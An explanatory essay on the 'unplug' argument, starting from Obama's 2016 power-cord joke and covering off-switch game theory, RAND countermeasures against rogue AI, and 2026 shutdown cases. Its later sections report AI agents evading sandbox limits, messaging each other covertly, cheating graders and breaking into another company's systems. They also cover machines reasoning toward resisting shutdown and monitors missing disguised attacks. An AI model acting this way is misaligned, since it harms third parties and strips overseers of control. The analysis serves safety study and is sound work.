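# Obama's 2016 joke about keeping someone near the power cord of a dangerous AI

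## What Obama said about AI in October 2016

In October 2016 the technology magazine Wired published a conversation about artificial intelligence (AI) between Barack Obama, then three months from the end of his presidency, and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. When they discussed how anyone would know that machines as capable as people were about to arrive, Obama joked that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", and that at the right moment "you gotta yank that electricity out of the wall, man". Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* reproduces a transcript that has a laugh between the two sentences. The joke is a short version of what can be called the unplug argument, the claim that a dangerous AI is no great threat because people can cut its power.

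Obama was guest editor of Wired's November issue, and according to MIT News he personally chose Ito to talk with him about AI. Scott Dadich, Wired's editor-in-chief, moderated. Futurism's *Obama* places the meeting in August, in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. Wired published the conversation online on 12 October. Ito, an entrepreneur and lab director, came to argue that AI had become a problem for society at large and that computer scientists could not solve it alone. The dangers of AI were one of many topics, along with self-driving cars, research funding, jobs and Star Trek.

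Obama distinguished between specialized and general AI. Specialized AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or driving a car. General AI would match or exceed people across the full range of mental tasks, and nobody had built it by 2016. Obama called this "generalized AI" and explained it through movies in which computers get smarter than people, conclude that people are "not all that useful", and either drug them into contentment or keep them in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* quotes his impression that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that", an estimate he credited to his top science advisers. His description combines having human-level abilities with turning on people, but a machine could do the first without the second. His estimate addresses only when machines might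 gain those abilities, not whether they would turn on people.

In *Obama Reassures USA*, an article for the news site Inverse, Crosbie quotes Obama as saying that general AI is worth thinking about because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions about choice and free will that already matter for specialized AI. Obama saw specialized AI already in use in medicine, transport and electricity distribution. He expected it to bring great prosperity if people handled it well, but he worried about lost jobs, lower wages and more inequality. A prominent example that year was AlphaGo, Google's Go program. Crosbie recounts that in its match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so strange that other professionals took it for a glitch.

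### The exchange on danger

Obama also started with Go when he discussed what could go wrong. *Cyberattacks on Nuclear Power Plants*, an article by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recounts this part of the conversation in order. Obama reasoned that if a computer can play a game with that many variations, a program that maximizes profits on the New York Stock Exchange is "probably within sight". He said a person or organization that got one first "could bring down the stock market pretty quickly", or at least shake people's trust in it. He called this the more immediate concern and a solvable one.

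His next example was a program told to "go penetrate the nuclear codes" and work out how to launch some missiles. If that was its only job, and it taught itself and was very good at it, Obama said, "then you've got problems".

In both examples a person picks the goal, so they are cases of misuse, where people use AI as a tool to do harm, rather than cases where an AI does harm without being told to. The nuclear example is closer to the border, since a self-teaching program with a single aim might find methods its owner never considered. Obama did not discuss that possibility. He talked about who would send such a program, and said he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He told them to worry about the capacity of hostile actors, state or non-state, to penetrate systems.

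Outlets quote this instruction slightly differently. NTI has Obama saying "I think my directive", while Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears*, which draws on Wired's video, has "part of my directive". Both versions include the key phrase "as much yet". Obama was ranking two dangers as of 2016, and he left room for the order to change.

Obama then played down how new the problem was. In the excerpt printed in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he says the task is "not conceptually different" from much of the cybersecurity work already under way. Futurism's excerpt includes the next sentence, in which he says that defenders will have to improve because the people deploying these systems are going to be a lot better too. He did think the danger was close, and Nextgov quotes him as saying that the vulnerability of many systems would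 be "coming around pretty quick".

Obama gave a serious answer about general AI and then made the joke. The serious answer appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of general AI. Obama mentioned people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines, and he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks", signs that general intelligence was approaching. He guessed that it might take "three decades, five decades", "if ever", because some people argued that the problem was harder than it looked. With that much notice, he thought, our children or grandchildren would see it coming and figure it out.

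Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of generalized AI within ten years. He thought it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that one could monitor the field for them. Obama replied with the power-cord line. The "it" in "right when you see it about to happen" is therefore the arrival of general AI, and the person by the socket is supposed to act just before then, based on the monitoring Ito described. The joke and the serious answer both depend on there being a warning and on somebody reading it correctly. Nobody in the room discussed whether pulling the cord would then work.

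Obama also described another way to stop a threat, in more detail, in a passage that the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) reprinted in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*. Obama said that people traditionally think of security as "armor or walls", but that he found himself looking to medicine. He saw a cyberattack as more like an infection than a column of tanks, because a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) might get into a great many systems. He spent a lot of time worrying about pandemics, and said that walls would not keep out the next airborne flu. Protection would instead come from a public health system in every part of the world, triggers that show when something is emerging, and quick procedures for making vaccines. He thought this model might also be useful for "the AI threats".

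The joke about the power cord is hard to reconcile with the public health model. Unplugging one machine can't stop a worm that has spread to thousands, and the public health model assumes that some infections will get in. This passage, rather than the joke, probably gives Obama's considered view in 2016 of how to contain dangerous software.

### The White House report of the same day

On 12 October the White House also released a report by the National Science and Technology Council, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. Its subcommittee on AI, which had members from the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and many civilian departments, drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses to a call for comments. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith,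 the government's chief technology officer, signed the cover letter, so the report is a fair guide to what Obama's advisers had been telling him.

Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable, human-level intelligence within 20 years, or before late 2036. The main text gives the same estimate less precisely. It uses "Narrow AI" for what Obama called specialized AI, describes "a broad chasm" between it and general AI, and agrees with what it calls the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It gives two reasons: attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway over many decades, and the field had a record of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but this took forty years.

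A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Later pages, which MIRI quotes, describe a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036, because someone who gives even odds for 2040 would need to put nearly all of that probability into the last four years. The council reasonably called such predictions highly uncertain, but the cover letter conveys little of that uncertainty.

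*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the worry that a sufficiently intelligent AI might design a better one, which would design a better one again, until machines were far beyond human understanding or control. People might then no longer decide their own future, or might die out. The report expresses doubt that this kind of growth is likely or even possible, and describes a gradual rise as just as plausible. It advises that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", partly because the risk is distant and partly because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified. The best preparation, according to the report, is to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

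This argument is stronger than a forecast because it holds even if the forecast is somewhat wrong. It would be weaker if general AI required something that ordinary security work would never supply, and at least one of the 161 responses named a candidate. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, submitted four research topics on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. One was "interruptibility", or how to avoid giving an intelligent algorithm a reason to resist human interference, so that people can halt even a highly capable system in an emergency. His submission treated the kind of shutdown Obama joked about as an open research problem, and the White House science office had published it with the other responses on 6 September, five weeks before the joke appeared.

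Other respondents were closer to the president's view. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI operates within the limits humans permit, and that the focus should be on how people might use it harmfully, through error or malice. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence. He still took loss of control seriously as an engineering problem, because autonomous systems can act faster and on a wider scale than people can monitor, as high-speed trading had already shown.

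The council had also asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was getting near, which is the question behind Obama's "benchmarks" and Ito's "breakthroughs". Some researchers would watch for single systems that could handle broader and messier work, such as a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others expected AI's separate methods to merge gradually into one. Others pointed to specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, the ability to apply what a system has learned in one task to a range of new ones. A person stationed at the power cord in 2016 would therefore have had no agreed signal for when to pull it.

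### How the press took it

Most reporters were more interested in jobs than in hackers or an AI catastrophe. Obama had encouraged this by saying that few people worried about the singularity (the point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence), while many worried about whether a machine would replace them at work. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* focused on jobs and the ethics of AI products. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) covered the White House report and highlighted its line about long-term concerns and current policy.

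Ethan Chiel, reporting for Fusion, wrote in the Splinter article that if general AI does emerge, the president "advises" having somebody near the power cord to shut it down if things go haywire. Chiel left out the laugh and changed the timing, since Obama's person pulls the plug when general AI is about to happen, rather than when something goes wrong. The change is small and the article is light, but it turns a quip about spotting a milestone into an emergency plan. Chiel correctly reported Ito's remark that only "a few people" expected general AI soon.

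Aditya Madanapalle (2016) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, for the Indian news site Firstpost, that Ito believes true general AI may be as little as ten years away. Ito had actually attributed that forecast to others and explained why he doubted it.

Crosbie's article for Inverse includes only Obama's reassurance, without the joke or the warning about hostile actors. Uproxx opened with the news that Obama "too fears a robot uprising" and then reported that he did not expect one any time soon. Wired's own news story emphasized the danger. Its opening, which OODA Loop reprinted, is about an AI with the task of stealing American nuclear codes, and its headline was about the president's concern that an AI could hack the country's nukes. Obama was relaxed about general AI but alarmed about hackers, and someone who read only the Inverse article or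 only Wired's news story would have seen just one of these views.

People who worked on security focused on Obama's security remarks. Schneier introduced the public health passage with only the words "Interesting interview". One reader in the comments found the phrase "AI threats" so out of place in a discussion of cybersecurity that he suspected a transcription error, which suggests how odd the idea could sound in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that Obama was right to worry. Of the 47 states in its 2016 index that had weapons-usable nuclear material or facilities vulnerable to sabotage, 20 had no regulations on cybersecurity at nuclear sites. It had also convened a group of policy and military advisers on the vulnerability of nuclear command systems to hacking. The article hardly mentions AI after quoting Obama, which is consistent with his claim that the problem was not conceptually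 new.

MIRI, the organization discussed here that was most concerned about general AI, quoted the answer about benchmarks but not the joke. Later writers have mostly done the same, and they rarely cite the power-cord line by name. The clearest citation is in the Wikipedia article, which in May 2023 had the exchange between Ito and Obama under "Intermediate views", next to a passage from Hillary Clinton's memoir about coming home from Silicon Valley "more alarmed" each time. Obama's joke is more an example of the unplug argument than a source of it, because the idea is much older. A note in the same article quotes Alan Turing, in a lecture that the BBC broadcast more than sixty years before the interview, imagining that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

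## The arguments for and against relying on the plug

Obama's joke skips over a good deal that has to go right between the first sign of danger and a dead machine. Written out, the unplug argument has six premises:

1. People notice the danger in time.
2. They know which machines to stop.
3. They can reach those machines.
4. They agree to act.
5. The cut is complete, so nothing dangerous keeps running elsewhere.
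6. The cost of the cut is bearable.

In the joke, one person stands beside a single machine with one cord and is warned in time, so it is clear which machine to stop, how to reach it, and who decides. No hospital depends on the machine, and no copies of it are running elsewhere.

All six premises have to be true for the plan to work. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would be true only about 53 percent of the time. They aren't really independent, since a government that had kept track of the right data centers could probably also get into them, but the plan can still be unreliable even if each premise is plausible. On the other hand, the plug doesn't have to work every time if it is one of several safeguards.

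### The case for the plug

Other prominent people have made the same claim. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told an audience at Harvard that some years after general AI arrives, computers will start talking to each other in a language people probably can't understand, and their collective intelligence will then rise very rapidly. His answer was "We're going to unplug them all." *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026 that people would "always have something to stop them". He called it "a little gear", giving about as little technical detail as Obama did.

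The best argument for relying on the plug is the physical size of the largest AI systems. Anyone with access can copy software in minutes, but these systems run in data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts, and sometimes gigawatts. Such a site needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and usually several official permits. Its owner can't easily hide it or move it quickly, so the authorities should be able to find and reach it.

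Some utilities already have arrangements for large computing sites to cut their power use. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec can require its blockchain customers to drop to 5 percent of their recent peak demand on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to cut its data centers' demand by up to a gigawatt when the grid is under strain. These arrangements are meant to protect the grid and depend on the customer's cooperation. A site with its own generators could ignore the utility, so someone would have to go there to shut it down.

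The chance of noticing the danger in time depends on how quickly AI improves. If abilities grow gradually, which the White House report described as plausible, weak systems will probably misbehave before strong ones do, and people will get some practice at stopping them.

Some people also doubt that an AI would resist being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions the view that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody has explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. If that were right, unplugging it would be a logistical problem, and the people who own the buildings that house the machines would have the advantage.

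### Noticing, finding and reaching the machine

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered with six kinds of property that make any system hard to unplug:

- rapid gains in power
- gains in power, or harmful aims, that people fail to perceive
- redundancy, meaning that no single failure stops the system
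- people's dependence on the system
- the means to defend itself
- the ability to spread

None of these is unique to AI. Wildfires spread, and people have long called certain banks too big to fail. Enough of any one of the six can make a system very hard to stop.

Relying on the plug assumes that people will notice the danger in time. If a system gains power quickly enough, even someone with full access to the switch can be too late. Schmidt's version is very vulnerable to this problem because he puts the unplugging after the rapid rise has begun, when there is least time to organize it. A slower rise doesn't help if nobody notices it, and Sourbut argued that researchers understood too little about the inner workings of large neural networks to tell what aims, if any, a network had.

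A defender of relying on the plug can reply that people don't need to know a machine's aims to see that it has broken into a bank. That reply is fair for crude failures by weak systems, which leave traces in ordinary logs. It fails for a system that behaves well until it is hard to stop, and people can't rule out such a system by watching its behavior from outside.

Scribner objects that there is no single plug to pull, since a company can turn off individual servers but powerful AI systems run across many. Sourbut's point about redundancy strengthens this objection. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious defect, so they deliberately build large internet services to keep running even if somebody pulls the power cord on some of their machines, as in Obama's joke.

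This objection is weaker than it looks when a company wants to stop its own system. Engineers who spread a service over ten sites can usually shut it down at all ten, since redundancy mostly protects against outsiders and accidents. Copies running on machines the company doesn't control are a more serious problem. Training a large model takes far more hardware than running a finished one, so a stolen or escaped copy could run in a data center whose owner has no idea what it is. The physical argument is therefore strong for stopping someone from building the next system, but much weaker for stopping a finished system outside its developer's control.

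### A machine that expects the plug

Nick Bostrom objects that a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't passively let people unplug it. He raised this a year before the Wired interview in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), after asking the audience to imagine an AI whose only goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem. The AI might do best by turning the planet into a giant computer. People could prevent that, so it would have a reason to treat them as threats, even though nobody made it hostile to them.

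Bostrom then addressed the reply that "we'd just shut it off". He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity, since they certainly had reasons to. He pretended to choke to show that people do have such a switch. He argued that it had not protected them from us because humans are intelligent adversaries who can "anticipate threats and plan around them", and that a superintelligent machine could do the same much better.

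Bostrom also doubted that people could keep the machine confined. Human hackers find bugs all the time, so even a supposedly secure software environment probably has some. If the network cable were disconnected, the machine could still manipulate the staff, as hackers routinely do to get passwords. It might also pretend to malfunction, then manipulate the programmers who examine it. Bostrom concluded that "we should not be confident that we have this under control".

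The chimpanzee comparison leaves out that the builders of an AI can test early versions of it and control its power supply from the start. Chimpanzees didn't build humans and had no such advantages over them. Bostrom's objection is strongest for a system that is already much more capable than its keepers and has had time to prepare, but it barely addresses how a system would reach that point without anybody stopping it earlier. Relying on the plug therefore depends heavily on people noticing the danger in time.

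A machine could resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Staying on helps with nearly any task, so a machine with a fixed goal and the ability to plan has a reason to stay on. The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In slides for his talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. It adds that it should also Taser all the other Starbucks customers. Schmidt came close to the same idea in his Harvard talk, where he imagined a computer that learns it needs electricity and hacks into a hospital to take it. Such a machine would presumably try to stop people from unplugging it too.

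In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that staying on helps a machine achieve a wide range of goals, but denies that this is enough to show that AI threatens human survival. A machine may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and these may outweigh whatever it gains by staying on. The argument also has to hold in cases where the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Such a catastrophe would badly set back most goals, such as running a chain of coffee shops, which depends on having customers.

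Thorstad also considers a theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed to what it expects if somebody presses it. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent will reliably act to prevent the pressing. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them, so a designer might avoid the theorem's conclusion by building a machine that objects to tampering as such. Thorstad also raises the possibility that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers once somebody has made a request. His example is his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting thing in his mouth but drops it when asked.

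Thorstad is right that the coffee argument gives a machine a motive to resist being unplugged but doesn't show how often that motive would prevail. Bostrom would presumably answer that the mathematics machine is a case in which catastrophe serves the goal, and that designers could leave something important out of a goal without realizing it. The dispute depends mainly on how often they would do so, which reasoning about goals in general can't settle. But anyone who relies on the plug needs good grounds to expect the machine to comply, and showing that its resistance is unproven doesn't provide them. Thorstad's argument also concerns only existential catastrophe, and a coffee-fetching robot could do a lot of damage short of that without harming the person it serves.

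### Who pulls it, and what it costs

Sourbut asks who Schmidt's "we" is and how they would agree to unplug something. It could mean the company that runs the system, the utility, the government of the country where the data center is, or all the governments whose citizens are in danger. These groups have different interests. Some may be in competition, and a state that fears its rival's AI will be slow to switch off its own.

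Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, made a similar point in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He described the danger as a coordination problem and argued that countries need the ability to agree to stop pushing the frontier of AI, and to verify and enforce that agreement. He said they lacked that ability and certainly lacked the political will. He used "off switch" to mean having the technical, institutional and legal means to stop, not a decision to use them.

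The agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions about an off switch, including who should control it, which legal powers would apply, when to press it and how far AI could spread before a switch became infeasible. One suggestion is to start with a switch that covers only the United States, which would be easier to build but could not shut down a system running elsewhere.

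Dependence on an AI system makes it harder for people to agree to unplug it. Bostrom put dependence first among his reasons for doubt and asked where the off switch to the internet is. Once hospitals, payment systems and offices run on an AI system, unplugging it hurts people immediately, while the danger this averts may be uncertain. Anyone who would lose a livelihood, a service or a comfort has a reason to object. Sourbut expected dependence to become an obstacle before any machine learned to defend itself, and he thought attachment to AI friends and companions might matter as much as money.

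Planning can reduce the harm from cutting the power. Operators could decide in advance which work they can interrupt, as some large electricity customers already do. They can usually pause the training of a new model for a week, but not a system that supports an emergency room. Hospitals could keep their older methods in working order. These steps would make a partial cut bearable, and many emergencies may require no more than that. Planning helps less if the dangerous system is also the indispensable one.

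### The off-switch game

In November 2016, a month after the interview, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned the informal arguments about resistance into mathematics. Their off-switch game is a simple model of when a machine gains by letting a person switch it off. A robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means telling the person what it proposes and waiting for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. The person knows whether the action is good but can't fully explain it to the robot.

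Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 - 4 = 2 on average. If the robot instead defers to a person who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one never happens, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving its switch alone. A shutdown is evidence that the action was bad, because a sensible person would use the switch only in that case, and not acting then serves the robot's goal too.

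But the person may judge wrongly, with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 - e, which contributes 6 - 6e to the average, and a bad one goes ahead with probability e, which contributes -4e. Deferring is therefore worth 6 - 10e.

| The robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | 2 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 10 percent of the time | 5 |
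| Defer to a person who errs 40 percent of the time | 2 |
| Defer to a person who errs half the time | 1 |

Deferring is better than acting only while e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure would defer only to someone who errs less than one time in a hundred. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which clearly shouldn't give the child an off switch.

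The formula is a simple case of one in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which lets the person's error rate differ between good actions and bad ones. If the person approves everything, the robot gets an average of 2, the same as it would get alone, so asking does no harm. But if the person blocks every bad action and more than two-thirds of the good ones, the robot's average falls below 2. In this example, the robot's reason to get around the person comes from needless shutdowns. This is a problem for a guard at the power cord, who may well pull it too often without an agreed signal.

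The robot defers because it is uncertain, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proved again that this uncertainty is necessary, in a version of the problem where the person sends the machine messages about their preferences. But designers can't simply add more uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes ineffective if it has too little confidence in its own estimates and hard to correct if it has too much.

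The game's most generous assumption is that the robot is trying to serve the person and has a sound model of what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) removes the second part (CIRL is the wider theory from which the game comes). In its example, the machine has a 10 percent chance of carrying a programming error that reverses a sign in its goal. In half of those cases, it takes an action that reduces the person's payoff by 50, whatever the person orders. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, and since no run can yield more than 2, the person loses on average with any strategy. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience instead, the person can gain 0.9 on average, until the machine finds a way to avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concluded that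 the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The game's good result depends on nothing having gone wrong, so it doesn't cover the failures for which people mostly want the button.

The machine may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code works with. A mismatch may crash the computer or merely fail to delete anything. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking, because a mistake there does little harm, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational, the assistant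 serves them best by sometimes acting without asking. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, the obvious remedy, can make the machine defer less.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer. The original game also covers only a single decision, assumes that answering is no burden to the person, and makes that person the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act.

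The game doesn't address most of the six premises. Its switch always works, there is only one robot to switch off, and nobody else depends on it. The game also has only one person, whose interests the robot serves by definition. A thief or a hostile government could build a machine that defers perfectly, and the person at its switch would be the one who told it to go after the nuclear codes. Russell ends his slides by calling the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved", and misuse was the danger Obama ranked first.

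## Whether a dangerous AI could be switched off today

As of December 2026, people can switch off an AI model that runs only on computers its developer controls, and they did so at least twice that year, neither time by pulling a power cord. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, cites that shutdown in his case for a shutdown law. In July OpenAI stopped a group of its own AI agents that had broken into another company, but only more than a week after the break-in began, because OpenAI hadn't known about it.

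### Finding the cord

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. To offer it as a service, a company loads copies of the file onto many chips, usually in several data centers, and software sends each request to a free copy, so the service has no single plug. An agent, a model that takes actions such as running programs or opening web pages, is even less tied to one place, because the model can run in one building while its actions affect computers in another.

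Kill switches for such systems are therefore mostly software. The company can stop running the model, lock out its users, or cancel the passwords and keys an agent needs. Scribner describes a commercial example, the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials does little to stop an agent that has found a way in without them.

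Switching off a model this way assumes that its weights stay where they are. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can stop every copy it runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Its developer can take the file off a website but can't recall the copies, so ordering the developer to shut the model down wouldn't stop them. OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its own agents had shown in July.

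In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, examined what could be done about a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. He considered only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach, against an AI that threatened people on a huge scale. His three candidates were nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and other AI programs.

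The explosions would emit electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody can predict how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing sites may have especially good shielding. The pulses might do more harm to power grids than to computing sites, and people need the grids as much as the AI does. Other nuclear states would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

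Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. The United States has some advantage with the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its root servers are based there. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so lookups would keep working for about a day, and the AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping networks from routing traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States.

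Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 submarine cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. The AI would also still be running on every machine it had reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

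The AI programs could either copy themselves widely to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer rates them as relatively more likely to work, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. The restrictions needed to make a hunter program safe might also keep it from winning, although it could have whole data centers to itself while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could.

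Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centers, but notes that authorities who can identify specific targets would probably do better to cut power to a cluster or a region than to use nuclear pulses. Pulling the power cord is therefore still a good option, but only while people know where the AI is. After that, the options are much worse.

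### Noticing in time

The best evidence on whether anyone would notice comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with each other. They got around both restrictions, left one another messages on an internal server, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

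OpenAI had earlier chances to catch this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't grasp what this meant. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the server. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages as a side effect. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again with a new message board.

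The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's own alarm flagged suspicious use of credentials inside OpenAI, which had by then become the agents' focus again. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and announced its involvement on 21 July. It also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

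Once OpenAI understood the problem, stopping the agents seems to have been fairly simple. OpenAI controlled the machines that ran the model, and it describes no copy of the weights running elsewhere. Strictly speaking, loss of control means that the operators can't stop a system. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point during nine days in July, but it didn't know it needed to.

Someone also has to work out whose system is responsible. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was a key need for shaping the international response. In the real case, OpenAI discovered four days after Hugging Face's announcement that its own agents had done it.

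OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above a set capability level use tools. The monitors page researchers and security engineers when an agent does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

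OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew how this incident had unfolded, and a future model might write less revealing notes. An earlier alarm also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's own staff gave a warning about six weeks before the breach, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood it. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the better alarm, because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

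Software can still do a lot in thirty minutes. During the break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. That would remove the delay, but also the person by the power cord. A false alarm could stop important work before anyone checked whether the alarm was real.

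Other companies' monitors have gaps too. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed to be difficult, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The results reveal little about how it performs on average, but the attacks are a reasonable model of a system that is trying to hide.

### Whether the system would interfere

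In tests, some models have resisted being shut down. The tests don't show how common resistance would be in ordinary use, or whether it would work against engineers who control the machines.

As far as OpenAI could tell, the agents in the Hugging Face incident weren't trying to stay on. OpenAI identified four patterns behind their behavior, which were cheating to get a better score, persisting at tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, and they kept attacking Hugging Face even though this didn't improve their scores.

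Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the group, although nobody had told them to value either. This is uncomfortably close to Russell's coffee-fetching robot. An agent that treats a security barrier as an obstacle to its task might treat a shutdown the same way. But some agents read the message board and refused to join in. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The same model can apparently behave very differently in different settings, so it is hard to predict from a test what it would do in an emergency.

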